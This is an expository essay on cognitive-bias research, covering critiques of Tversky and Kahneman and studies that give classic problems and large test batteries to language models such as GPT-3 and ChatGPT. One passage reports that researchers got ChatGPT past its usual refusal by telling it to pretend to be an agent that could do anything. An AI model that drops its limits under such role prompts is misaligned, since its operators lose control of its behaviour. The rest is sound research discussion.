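Even a clear error by one person can have more than one possible cause. Someone who answers 80% to the cab problem may have ignored the base rate, or may have confused the chance that the witness says "Blue" when the cab is Blue, which is 80%, with the chance that the cab is Blue when the witness says so. Bar-Hillel's intercom problem helps to separate these explanations, because someone who confused the two chances should have answered 80% there too, but the median answer was 48%.

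The cause of anchoring is harder to establish. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, but their instructions to move up or down from the number on the wheel may have encouraged this. In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that considering whether the answer might be 65 brings to mind facts that fit a high number, and that people then base their estimates on those facts. Either explanation would lead us to expect the median estimates of 25 and 45.

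## Theoretical disputes: when is an answer an error?

An answer is an error only if the norm is right and the person was answering the question the experimenter meant to ask. Critics of Tversky and Kahneman have disputed whether either condition holds. They have also argued that people go wrong because of the way a problem presents its numbers, and that researchers collect failures and overlook successes.

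### Is the norm right?

The most sweeping objection came from the philosopher L. J. Cohen, who argued in 1981 that no experiment could show people to be irrational. As the psychologist Craig McKenzie summarises the argument, we accept a theory of how people should reason only if it agrees with our intuitions, so people are the judges of what is rational. In Cohen's view, if they give the "wrong" answer, either they lack training in probability or the experimenter has applied the wrong rule.

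Cohen's view has some historical support. The St Petersburg paradox, which dates from 1713, concerns a gamble with an infinite average payout that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Mathematicians gave up the rule that a rational person maximises average winnings rather than conclude that everyone was being foolish. But people have intuitions about rules as well as about cases, and the two can conflict. The squash players in Kahneman and Tversky's example changed their minds as soon as they heard the argument. If intuition settles the matter, it is hard to see why their first thought should count for more than their second. McKenzie reports that most psychologists were not persuaded by Cohen.

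A narrower objection is that the experimenter may have applied the right norm to an oversimplified situation. The usual answer to the cab problem, 41%, assumes that the witness named colours on the night of the accident just as in the court's test. In 1983 Michael Birnbaum pointed out that a witness who knows most cabs are Green might say "Blue" only when the cab looked very blue, which would make the testimony stronger evidence. For a witness who makes as many correct identifications as possible, he put the probability that the cab was Blue at 82%, close to the 80% that people typically give. His argument can't explain base-rate neglect in general, though. The threshold for a positive blood test doesn't rise when a disease is rare, yet almost half of the Harvard students and doctors ignored the rarity of the disease in their problem.

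Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute in Germany, questioned whether the laws of probability apply to Linda. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory. To a *frequentist*, a probability is how often something happens in a long series of similar cases. A coin has a probability of landing heads because we can toss it repeatedly, but Linda either is a bank teller or is not. On this view, "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" is meaningless, so no answer about it can be an error. *Bayesians*, by contrast, treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a single event. Gigerenzer (2001) added that a question about a single event does not specify a group of similar cases, so people supply their own. In the cab problem, someone might want to know the proportions among cabs that work at night.

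Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, called this position "normative agnosticism" and thought it far too permissive. It would mean that someone who gave a 99% chance both to an event and to its not happening had made no mistake. They also pointed out that the conjunction rule follows from logic alone and requires only a judgement of which statement is more probable, without any numbers. Most people agree that a particular patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, whether or not either event has a definite probability. Most of the biases in the 1974 article, including anchoring, do not involve the probability of single events.

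Gigerenzer replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) with the example of a patient who is already close to death. A sensible person might say that this patient is more likely to die within a week, taking the alternative to mean the rest of the year. He also found it odd to defend a norm by appealing to the public, whose intuitions were supposed to violate it, and said this brought Kahneman and Tversky close to Cohen. A later paper, *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, argues that his view was milder than agnosticism. On this reading, he accepted that norms for single events exist but complained that researchers had taken for granted what they were.

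Kahneman and Tversky's best evidence against either version is that most people also preferred betting that Linda is a feminist bank teller to betting that she is a bank teller. The first bet can win only if the second does, so these people reduced their chance of winning and got nothing in return.

### What did participants think the question meant?

Gigerenzer's example of the dying patient depends on how people interpret a question. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) develops this idea using the philosopher Paul Grice's claim that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the sketch of Linda is irrelevant, because the conjunction rule alone determines which of the two statements is more probable. People who expect the sketch to matter may therefore take "probable" in another of its dictionary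 senses, such as "plausible".

To find out how people understood "probability", Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the word to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. Another 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists, or both. None of these students broke the rule, and all but one of their 55 paraphrases of "frequency" were mathematical.

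The paraphrases are weaker evidence than they seem. The most common one was "possibility", which Hertwig and Gigerenzer counted as non-mathematical. But if it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it must be possible that she is a bank teller, so people who judge possibility should not prefer the combined statement either. "A plausible story" better justifies preferring it, because extra details can make a story more convincing.

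In another experiment, students in Salzburg first rated how good an example Linda was of each group, then ranked the probabilities. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reasoned that these students had already used the sketch and would not expect to be asked the same thing twice, so they would be more likely to read "probable" mathematically. Of these students, 59% broke the conjunction rule, compared with 88% of those who only ranked the probabilities. Among students who thought aloud, the figures were 27% and 82%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made such a difference. The result also fits attribute substitution, since people who have just judged resemblance may more easily notice that it differs from probability.

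Hertwig and Gigerenzer also estimated that between 20% and 50% of people take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, the misreading that Tversky and Kahneman had considered. In one study that they review, Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people who had done the Linda problem how they had understood the statement. Thirty-two had broken the conjunction rule, but only half of those said they had understood that Linda might or might not be a feminist. By this count, 26% of the 61 had made a real error. However, people may have chosen an interpretation afterwards to justify their answer. Rewording the problem to prevent the misreading has had mixed results. Macdonald and Gilhooly reduced violations from 75% to 21% by saying that Linda "may or may not be" a feminist, while Agnoli and Krantz found no sign that the misreading was responsible for violations.

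Macdonald proposed a misreading even for the dice game. If players thought only the number of reds and greens mattered, not their order, the longer sequence was the better bet, with a probability of 8.2% against 4.1%. But players were told they would win $25 if their chosen sequence appeared on successive rolls, so this seems a strained explanation for 65% of them. Misreadings probably explain much of the 85% result in the Linda problem, but not all conjunction errors.

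### Percentages and counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, blamed the way experimenters present numbers. In their main example, 1% of 40-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. What is the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer? When David Eddy put a similar question to physicians, 95 out of 100 answered between 70% and 80%. Bayes' rule gives

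(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078.

Now imagine an old doctor in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people in her lifetime. Ten had a certain disease, and 8 of those had a certain symptom. Of the 990 without the disease, 95 had the symptom. When a new patient comes in with the symptom, she needs only two of these numbers:

8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 0.078.

Counts like hers are *natural frequencies*, the numbers a person would collect by meeting cases one at a time. In Hoffrage's definition, they "have not been normalized with respect to the base rates". The 80% figure would be the same however rare the disease was, so anyone who starts from it has to multiply by the base rate. The doctor's 8 is small because the disease is rare, so she can ignore the base rate and still get the right answer. Saying "80 out of every 100 women with cancer" would not help, because it only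 restates the percentage.

When problems used natural frequencies, people with no training in statistics used Bayesian methods to reach up to half of their answers. Gigerenzer later described this as roughly a threefold improvement. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) also found that physicians gave the Bayesian answer 46% of the time when given frequencies.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared the earlier experiments to entering binary numbers into a pocket calculator designed for decimal ones. The calculator would produce nonsense, but this wouldn't show that it can't multiply. They also proposed an evolutionary explanation, that people and other animals have always learned from cases they encountered one after another, whereas percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century.

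Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had discovered the effect of frequencies on conjunction errors themselves, in the heart-attack problem. They thought counts help because people can see that one group lies inside another. They also cited an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, in which people diagnosed 250 patients one at a time, learning after each whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other, but people later estimated how often each symptom went with the rare disease as if the two diseases were equally common. Gigerenzer objected that Gluck and Bower had described the base rates as underused, not ignored, and that a later study by David Shanks had found no conclusive evidence of base-rate neglect.

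The improvement with natural frequencies shows that many people who fail with percentages can combine a base rate with new evidence. In Kahneman and Tversky's terms, their mistake is an error of application rather than of comprehension. The improvement does not prove the evolutionary explanation, because the counts also save people some of the arithmetic. Even with natural frequencies, at best about half of the answers were Bayesian.

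### The joint experiments

If asking for frequencies eliminated the conjunction fallacy, people should avoid it whether or not they see both statements about Linda. To test this, Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women like her. Among students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Other students estimated only one of the two. Their median answer was in the range 13–20 for bank tellers, but "more than 50" for bank tellers and active feminists.

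Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" had misled some students. They might have counted everyone who was a bank teller or a feminist, just as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes everyone who is either. He repeated the experiment in Munich, where 30% of the people who read "bank tellers and active feminists" asked which meaning was intended. On average, that group estimated that there were 337 such women in 1,000. Other groups estimated 132 bank tellers and 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", so the effect disappeared with the clearer wording.

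Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Hertwig suggested the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which can hardly mean "bank tellers or feminists". He predicted that this wording would remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. In the first experiment, they also estimated how many were high school teachers. Hertwig proposed leaving this item out of the second experiment. For the third, Kahneman proposed adding five extra items and having people rank all the items before making their estimates. The table gives the average estimates.

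| Description | One extra item | No extra items | Five extra items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. Neither had expected the extra items to matter so much. They agreed that these items lead people to compare categories, which makes conjunction errors more likely. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that people override the representativeness heuristic under some conditions. A second character, a bohemian called James who might be an artist or a Republican, produced no effect in the first experiment.

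Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a page that tracks replications, they found the effect for Linda but not for James, and no support for Hertwig's explanation.

Kahneman suggested that people who judge a single item pay closer attention to its wording, but he admitted that he had worked out this explanation of the second experiment only after seeing the results. This illustrates another of Gigerenzer's complaints, that "representativeness" is too vague to predict when an error will occur. When people give base rates too little weight, he wrote, researchers attribute the error to representativeness, and they could just as easily attribute the opposite error to anchoring. Kahneman and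 Tversky answered that representativeness doesn't need a definition in advance because experimenters can measure it by asking a separate group about resemblance. That is a fair answer about Linda, where the two rankings matched, but it doesn't help predict what will happen when someone adds high school teachers to the question.

### Which failures researchers study

The psychologist Lola Lopes accepted many of the experimental results but objected to the lesson people drew from them. Collins (2018), in *The Rhetoric of Irrationality*, quotes at length from her 1991 article of the same name. One of her examples is the question of whether R appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. Most people say the first, because it is easier to think of words that begin with R, but the third is correct. Of the 20 consonants Lopes considered, 12 are more common in first position and 8 in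 third. Tversky and Kahneman tested only consonants from the group of 8.

Lopes didn't accuse Tversky and Kahneman of cheating by choosing letters like R. A letter such as B really is more common in first position, so people would answer correctly whether they knew the facts or relied on how easily words came to mind. Only a letter like R, for which the two methods give different answers, can show which one people use. But questions chosen this way can't show how often people are wrong about letters, let alone about anything else. Lopes found that about a fifth of the citations of the 1974 *Science* article came from outside psychology, and that all of those used it to support the unqualified claim that people are poor decision-makers.

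Baruch Fischhoff, who had worked on several of the biases himself, had already conceded the main point in *Prejudices about Bias* (1985). He wrote that the central studies are "mute" on how good or bad people's judgement is, because nobody knows how common the conditions are in which heuristics mislead. He was more critical of those who assumed that better experiments would make the biases vanish. He reviewed attempts to remove two of them, overconfidence and hindsight bias, by correcting supposed flaws in the experiments, such as unimportant tasks, and found that none of the corrections had consistently worked.

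Gigerenzer thought that how experimenters selected questions could explain overconfidence, where people who say they are 90% sure are right only about 75% of the time. He argued that experimenters pick hard or misleading general-knowledge questions, so a random sample should remove the effect. Kahneman and Tversky answered that random samples had removed it when the questions were easy, but that substantial overconfidence remained in studies with slightly harder ones. Gigerenzer later extended the complaint to economists and policymakers in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018). He thought they treated biases as truisms and used them to justify government "nudges".

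### Coherence and accuracy

The conjunction rule tests whether judgements are coherent, but we usually also want them to be accurate. Suppose that 2% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 1% are feminist bank tellers. Estimates of 60% and 50% are coherent but far too high, while estimates of 2% and 3% break the conjunction rule but are within two percentage points of the true figures.

Coherence still has some connection with accuracy. Suppose we score each probability by its squared distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false, and add up the scores. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower total, whatever happens. For example, estimates of 2% and 3% could both be replaced with 2.5%. If Linda is not a bank teller, the total falls from 0.0013 to 0.00125, and it also falls if she is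 a bank teller, feminist or not. But the improvement is tiny, and a test of coherence alone can't show that 60% is too high.

Kahneman and Tversky used both standards, comparing some judgements with measured quantities and others with the laws of probability. Hertwig and Gigerenzer doubted that consistency is always sensible. One principle of consistent choice is that adding a third option should not reverse a preference between the first two. A polite dinner guest violates this principle by refusing the last pastry but taking one when there are two.

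They also disputed whether a difference between groups shows incoherence, since nobody gave both answers. When they repeated the word-counting problem, one group estimated an average of 425 "ing" words, and another estimated an average of 212 words with "n" in the sixth position. Of the people who saw both questions, only 26% broke the rule by giving the higher estimate for "ing" words. Kahneman and Tversky thought the objection no more reasonable than rejecting a drug trial because no patient had taken both drugs. The analogy works if the claim is that people are disposed to answer the two questions inconsistently. It doesn't show that they would stand by both answers if they saw them side by side.

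### Making good use of limited time

*Resource-rational analysis*, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed with colleagues, sets a standard for the method a person uses rather than for the answer. A method is resource-rational if no other would do better once we account for the time and computation each requires. By this standard, a heuristic can be the best choice even though it produces biased answers.

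Anchoring is a good example. Suppose that, with unlimited time, you would estimate that 35% of the countries in the United Nations are African. You start from the number on the wheel, and each moment of thought halves the distance between your estimate and 35. The penalty is 1 unit for each percentage point of error and 5 units for each moment of thought.

If the wheel shows 10, you start 25 points away. The first step removes 12.5 points of error and the second removes 6.25, so both are worth 5 units. A third would remove only about 3, so you should stop at 28.75. If the wheel shows 65, the same reasoning makes you stop after two steps at 42.5. You have made the best use of your time in both cases, but your estimates differ by 13.75 points because of a random number. The anchoring index is 13.75/55, or 0.25. In general, if each step removes a fraction *f* of the remaining distance *d*, another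 step is worthwhile only while

*f* × *d* × (cost per point of error) > (cost per step).

The theory therefore predicts more anchoring when the penalty for taking time is higher, and less when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues reported both effects in 2018. However, Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel of fortune. Perhaps the payment was too small to make another step worthwhile, but a researcher who can choose the penalties after seeing the results can make almost any behaviour look rational. The calculation also doesn't explain why anyone would start from the number on the wheel.

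### The same objections applied to machines

Only some of these objections apply to language models as well as to people. Cohen's argument does not apply to a model, because it relies on people being the judges of what is rational. The frequentist objection applies to both, because if there is no such thing as the probability that Linda is a bank teller, neither a person nor a model can get it wrong.

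The objection about meaning is probably the most important for language models. In 1996, Gigerenzer wrote that no computer program had mastered the intelligent inferences people use to work out what a word like "probable" means in context. Language models now make such inferences routinely. They learned from text by people who expected one another's remarks to be relevant, so a model might also treat the sketch of Linda as a request to judge plausibility. Asking the model what it took "probable" to mean is unreliable, because its explanation may have little to do with how it produced the answer. A better test is to reword the question so that only one reading makes sense. If a user did mean "plausible", a model that applies the conjunction rule has misunderstood the question.

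Gigerenzer and Hoffrage intended their calculator argument to cover any system, so a model that fails with percentages may still be able to combine the same information when it is presented in another form. Their evolutionary explanation, however, applies only to living things. A model learns from text full of percentages, and there is no particular reason to expect it to handle counts more easily, though counts might still help by shortening the calculation.

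Lopes's objection is even stronger for machines. Tversky and Kahneman chose problems that fooled people. A model that does badly on those problems may do well elsewhere, and one that does well may make mistakes that no person would make and nobody has thought to test for. The objection to comparing groups is much weaker for machines, because researchers can ask the same model both versions of a problem in separate conversations. The resource-rational defence of anchoring depends on the limits of human thinking, and Griffiths has argued that machines have different limits.

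Erik Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, has a different complaint, about how AI enthusiasts use this research. In *The AI Enthusiast's Fantasy*, Larson (2025) objected to the "reams of research" that supposedly establish our natural stupidity. He expanded on this in Mind Matters' *The Linda Problem Revisited, As If Reality Matters*, arguing that believers in superintelligence disparage human thinking to make machines look better. He borrowed the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between "small worlds" with known rules, such as poker, and the "large world" of real life, where we often can't list the possible outcomes. He thinks the Linda problem judges people by the standards of a small world, and that computers do well only in small worlds.

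Larson is right that errors on selected puzzles don't show that people are stupid, but Lopes and Fischhoff made that point decades earlier. His account of the Linda problem is less reliable. He quotes Kay and King as saying that the participants "were not asked about probabilities but about likelihood", but Tversky and Kahneman's question used the word "probable". He also thinks that everyone who chose the second option read the problem as a story, but that does not explain the bets or the results of the joint experiments.

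At least one of his claims about machines is wrong. He wrote that self-driving cars had been stuck since about 2016, but Waymo runs a paid driverless taxi service in several US cities.

The essay names no enthusiast who argues that human error shows machines are intelligent, so it is hard to tell how common the argument is. It is a bad argument, because a person's mistake on the Linda problem is not evidence that a machine can do anything. Thaler's case for statistical models had better support, because it rested on direct comparisons of the models with experts.

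## Classic problems and large test batteries given to language models

The first researchers to test language models this way repeated the classic experiments. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave twelve vignettes to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released in 2020. The vignettes included the Linda problem, the cab problem, the hospital problem and the three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Binz and Schulz turned off the model's randomness so that it gave a single answer to each vignette, and they counted that answer as human-like if it was correct or a mistake that people commonly make. Where a problem offered only those two options, they added a third that was neither, because otherwise any answer would have counted as human-like.

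GPT-3 got six vignettes right and made a typical human mistake on the other six. It answered that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, that the two hospitals were about equally likely to have the most unusual days, and that the ball cost 10 cents. But it got the cab problem roughly right and solved a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In that puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4, but the correct answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule.

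GPT-3's score of twelve human-like answers out of twelve is less impressive than it sounds. Most people get the cab problem and the card puzzle wrong, so GPT-3's correct answers to these were human-like only in the sense that some people give them.

Small changes to the vignettes broke the pattern. When Binz and Schulz listed the same four cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. Nothing on the back of the K could break the rule, and K isn't the card that people usually choose by mistake. In the cab problem, where every cab is green or blue, they asked for the probability that the cab in the accident was black. GPT-3 answered 20%, which is the witness's error rate in the usual version. They also told it that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, which makes no sense, and it still answered that the ball cost 10 cents. Binz and Schulz concluded that the vignettes alone did not show that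 GPT-3 could pass as a human subject, partly because they might have been in its training data.

Longer experiments were more informative. GPT-3 had answered all three vignettes about cause and effect correctly, but it failed a longer experiment on the same subject. Another experiment used more than 13,000 choices between gambles and measured the average loss from not picking the better option. The largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, while three smaller versions did no better than chance.

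Binz and Schulz then repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 analysis, which compares choices between matched pairs of gambles, and found three of the six biases they looked for. GPT-3's preferences changed when a choice was about losses instead of gains. It preferred a guaranteed outcome to a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. It also gave more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance than to the difference between 41% and 42%. Tang and Kejriwal (2024), in *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, list the three missing biases, including the isolation effect, people's tendency to disregard whatever two options have in common. A system that chose as prospect theory describes should have shown all six biases, so finding only three is poor evidence that GPT-3 did.

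### New problems for GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Another difficulty with replays is that a company can change a model overnight, so a result shows only how one version behaved on one date. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*. In their early tests, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, consistently committed the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem. The day after Gaurav Suri described this in a widely read social media post, ChatGPT gave the correct answer. The team suspected that OpenAI had trained the model further on human feedback.

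They wrote new problems instead and gave them to both ChatGPT and people. In one, a woman with long hair and a colourful coat is reading in the corner of a café, and the choice is whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the second option in 18 of 20 conversations, and so did 10 of 20 people. This is a poor substitute for the Linda problem. The woman is already reading, so "who likes to read" adds very little and the two probabilities are almost equal. The people's even split is also what random guessing would produce on average.

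Their anchoring problem was better. They told ChatGPT to think of a random number between 10 and 20, to estimate whether John, a bartender in Memphis, had more or fewer books than that, and then to give the exact number of books. In other conversations the range was 100 to 200. They ran each version 30 times, always in a new conversation, and gave nearly the same instructions to 60 people. ChatGPT's estimates averaged 21 books with the low range and 106 with the high one, while the people's averaged 22.5 and 80.5.

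If we take the middle of each range as the anchor, we can work out a rough anchoring index from these averages:

ChatGPT: (106 − 21) / (150 − 15) ≈ 0.63

People: (80.5 − 22.5) / (150 − 15) ≈ 0.43

The anchors moved ChatGPT's estimates at least as far as people's. The difference at the high anchor was not quite statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT was more susceptible. The experimenters also chose the range, so people could reasonably have taken it as a hint, as with the figures for Turkey's population.

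Suri and colleagues found the wording by trial and error. ChatGPT usually refused to guess unless they gave it some details about John, but some details brought in other considerations. When they said he lived in Boston, for example, ChatGPT pointed out that the city has many universities. It was also more willing to answer when they told it to pretend to be an agent that could do anything. These adjustments were sensible, since a refusal can't show whether anchoring occurs. But prompts that researchers have adjusted until they work can show only that an effect is possible, not how often it happens when people use ChatGPT for their own purposes.

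A different anchoring experiment had the opposite result. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, argued that the usual questions were unsuitable for GPT-3 because its training had already given it facts such as the number of countries in Africa, and an anchor has little effect on an answer that a model gives with high confidence. The same problem had already spoiled six of the 14 psychology experiments that Peter Park, Philipp Schoenegger and Chongyang Zhu tried to repeat with GPT-3, which gave practically the same answer under every condition in those six.

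Shaki and colleagues asked GPT-3 for a quantity it could only guess, the length of a string of 40 to 60 random symbols. They wrote a few lines of code that set a variable to a number, the anchor, gave the string, and left GPT-3 to fill in the length. The anchor was between 10 and 29 in half of the 840 trials and between 71 and 90 in the rest. GPT-3's estimates averaged 41.5 after a small anchor and 41.3 after a large one. In another version, the anchor was the length of a different string, and estimates moved slightly away from it, averaging 45.8 after a short string and 42.0 after a long one.

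The two experiments may not conflict. Suri's team asked ChatGPT whether John had more or fewer books than the anchor, and Tversky and Kahneman asked the same kind of question after they spun the wheel of fortune. Shaki's team left this question out. If Strack and Mussweiler are right that anchoring comes from considering whether the anchor might be the answer, we shouldn't expect much of an effect without the question. The models were also different, and completing code is a very different task from guessing about a bartender.

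GPT-3 did show four other human patterns in the same study. For instance, people compare two numbers faster when the numbers are far apart. A language model's response time depends on the length of the text, not the question's difficulty, so Shaki and colleagues used the probability that GPT-3 gave to the correct answer. This probability was higher for numbers that were further apart and for animals of very different sizes. For months of the year, the pattern was the reverse of the human one, with the highest probability for months next to each other.

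In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi (2024) gave seven models classic problems and asked each question repeatedly. The models made many mistakes, but often not the ones people make, and the same model often gave different answers to the same question. Binz and Schulz couldn't have found this inconsistency, because they had turned off the randomness and recorded one answer per vignette. Their result of twelve out of twelve might have been different if they had sampled several answers to each.

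Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) reported the clearest change between early models in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. They wrote new questions modeled on the Cognitive Reflection Test. They also used semantic illusions, questions with a false assumption that people tend to miss, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. OpenAI's models gave the tempting wrong answer more often as they grew from the earliest versions to GPT-3. ChatGPT mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers prevented it from writing out its reasoning.

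The human-like mistakes appeared as the models improved, then disappeared as they improved further. This makes sense if a model has to understand a question fairly well to give the intuitive wrong answer, such as "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem. A model that makes fewer human-like errors can therefore be either stronger or weaker than one that makes more.

### How a test battery works

By 2024, researchers were generating thousands of tests at a time instead of taking a dozen from textbooks. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases with 30,000 tests, and spent less than $800 on access to the models.

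The researchers started with a chart of 188 named biases, ranked them by how often research on management decisions mentioned them, and kept the 30 highest-ranked biases that they could test. For each bias they wrote a control template and a treatment template, almost identical except for the part that is supposed to cause the bias. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, produced 200 scenarios by combining 25 groups of industries with eight kinds of manager and giving each manager a decision to make. It then filled gaps in the templates with details to suit each scenario. With five tests for each bias in each scenario, the full set contains 30,000 tests (200 × 30 × 5). The team checked 300 of them by hand and found three with flaws that might affect the result.

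In one of the anchoring tests, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. In the control version, the model chooses an allocation between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten. The treatment version only adds a question before this choice: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The model answers the two versions in separate conversations and can reason about the options before choosing one. In half of all tests, the options appear in reverse order because some models tend to choose whichever option comes first or last.

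Malberg and colleagues turn each pair of answers into a score between −1 and 1:

m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the control and treatment versions, and y₁ and y₂ are reference points that some tests need. The factor k is either 1 or −1, and it sets the sign so that a shift in the expected direction is positive. Most of the tests need no reference points, and the formula then becomes

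m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂).

Suppose a model allocates 50% in the control version and 70% after the question about 87%. We expect a high anchor to push the answer up, so we set k to −1. The simpler formula then gives −(50 − 70) / 70 ≈ 0.29. If the two answers are the same, the score is 0.

The score measures relative change, which can be misleading. When the manager moves the same share of the budget, an increase from 80% to 90% scores 0.11, one from 10% to 20% scores 0.5, and one from 0% to 10% gets the maximum score of 1. The anchoring index doesn't have this problem because it divides by the distance between the anchors, but it requires two anchors and wouldn't work for most of the other 29 biases.

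Each bias has 1,000 tests, so a consistent shift can't be an accident of one story, as it could be with Linda or John the bartender. The average scores were positive for most of the biases, and every model had a clear bias on at least some of them. Two biases had strongly negative shifts, the disposition effect (investors' tendency to sell shares that have gone up and keep those that have gone down) and status-quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are). In both cases the models preferred change more than people typically do.

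The team compared the models with one another and with random answers, but not with people, so these results are about differences between models. Nobody knows how a human marketing manager would score on the same tests. Some of the shifts may not be errors, because the prompt leaves out the fact that a computer program picked the 87.

### Why one score is not enough

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models for 30 biases. The table gives the scores of four of the models on three of the biases, including the bandwagon effect, a tendency to go along with what others think. The last row, which one could use to rank the models, gives the average size of each model's scores across all 30 biases, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.

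| Bias | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Loss aversion | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Bandwagon effect | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Average size, all 30 biases | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku have the same overall score, but GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a much stronger bandwagon effect and Claude 3 Haiku was much more sensitive to anchors. The overall score therefore wouldn't help someone choose between them for estimating costs, where anchoring matters, or for giving a second opinion on a committee's decision, where the bandwagon effect matters.

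A worse problem with the last row is that random answers score higher than any of the models. Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose its answers at random. Its positive and negative shifts cancel out, so its average score on each bias is close to 0. When the sign is ignored, its average is 0.54, while the 20 models range from 0.32 to 0.41. This is about what chance would produce. With 11 options from 0% to 100%, there are 121 possible pairs of answers, and their absolute scores under the simpler formula add up to 65, so the average is 65/121 ≈ 0.54.

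The overall score therefore combines bias with inconsistency. A model could lower it by becoming less biased or just by becoming more consistent. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, had one of the lowest scores, 0.32, but failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, also scored 0.32.

The wording of the tests matters as well. Pagliaro's Bias Strength Index study covered eleven biases in eight models, and for most of the biases the differences between wordings outweighed the statistical error. This undermines the usual way of reporting how precise a result is. Suppose a researcher writes W wordings of a test and asks each one n times. If the true scores of different wordings have a standard deviation of s, and repeated answers to the same wording have a standard deviation of r, the standard error of the overall average is

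√(s²/W + r²/(W × n)).

Asking each question more times reduces only the second part. With four wordings, 100 answers to each, s = 0.2 and r = 0.4, the standard error is about 0.10. A researcher who treats the 400 answers as independent will report 0.02. Increasing the number of answers per wording from 100 to 1,000 barely changes the true standard error, but adding 12 wordings halves it.

Error rates also depend on wording in experiments on people, as different versions of the Linda problem show. But psychologists have had fifty years to learn which changes of wording matter for people, and nobody knows in advance which will matter for a new model. Testing a model on one wording of a classic problem can show that it is capable of a human-like error. A large test battery can also show that the error persists across many stories and which models are more prone to it. Neither method can give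 a single score for a model's "susceptibility to bias" that still holds when someone rewords the questions.

### What happens as models improve

Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's bias and either its size or its general ability, as rated on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two answers is better. But they tested all 20 models at about the same time in 2024, and the models came from eight developers with different training methods. Studies that gave the same test to older and newer models have found both increases and decreases in bias.

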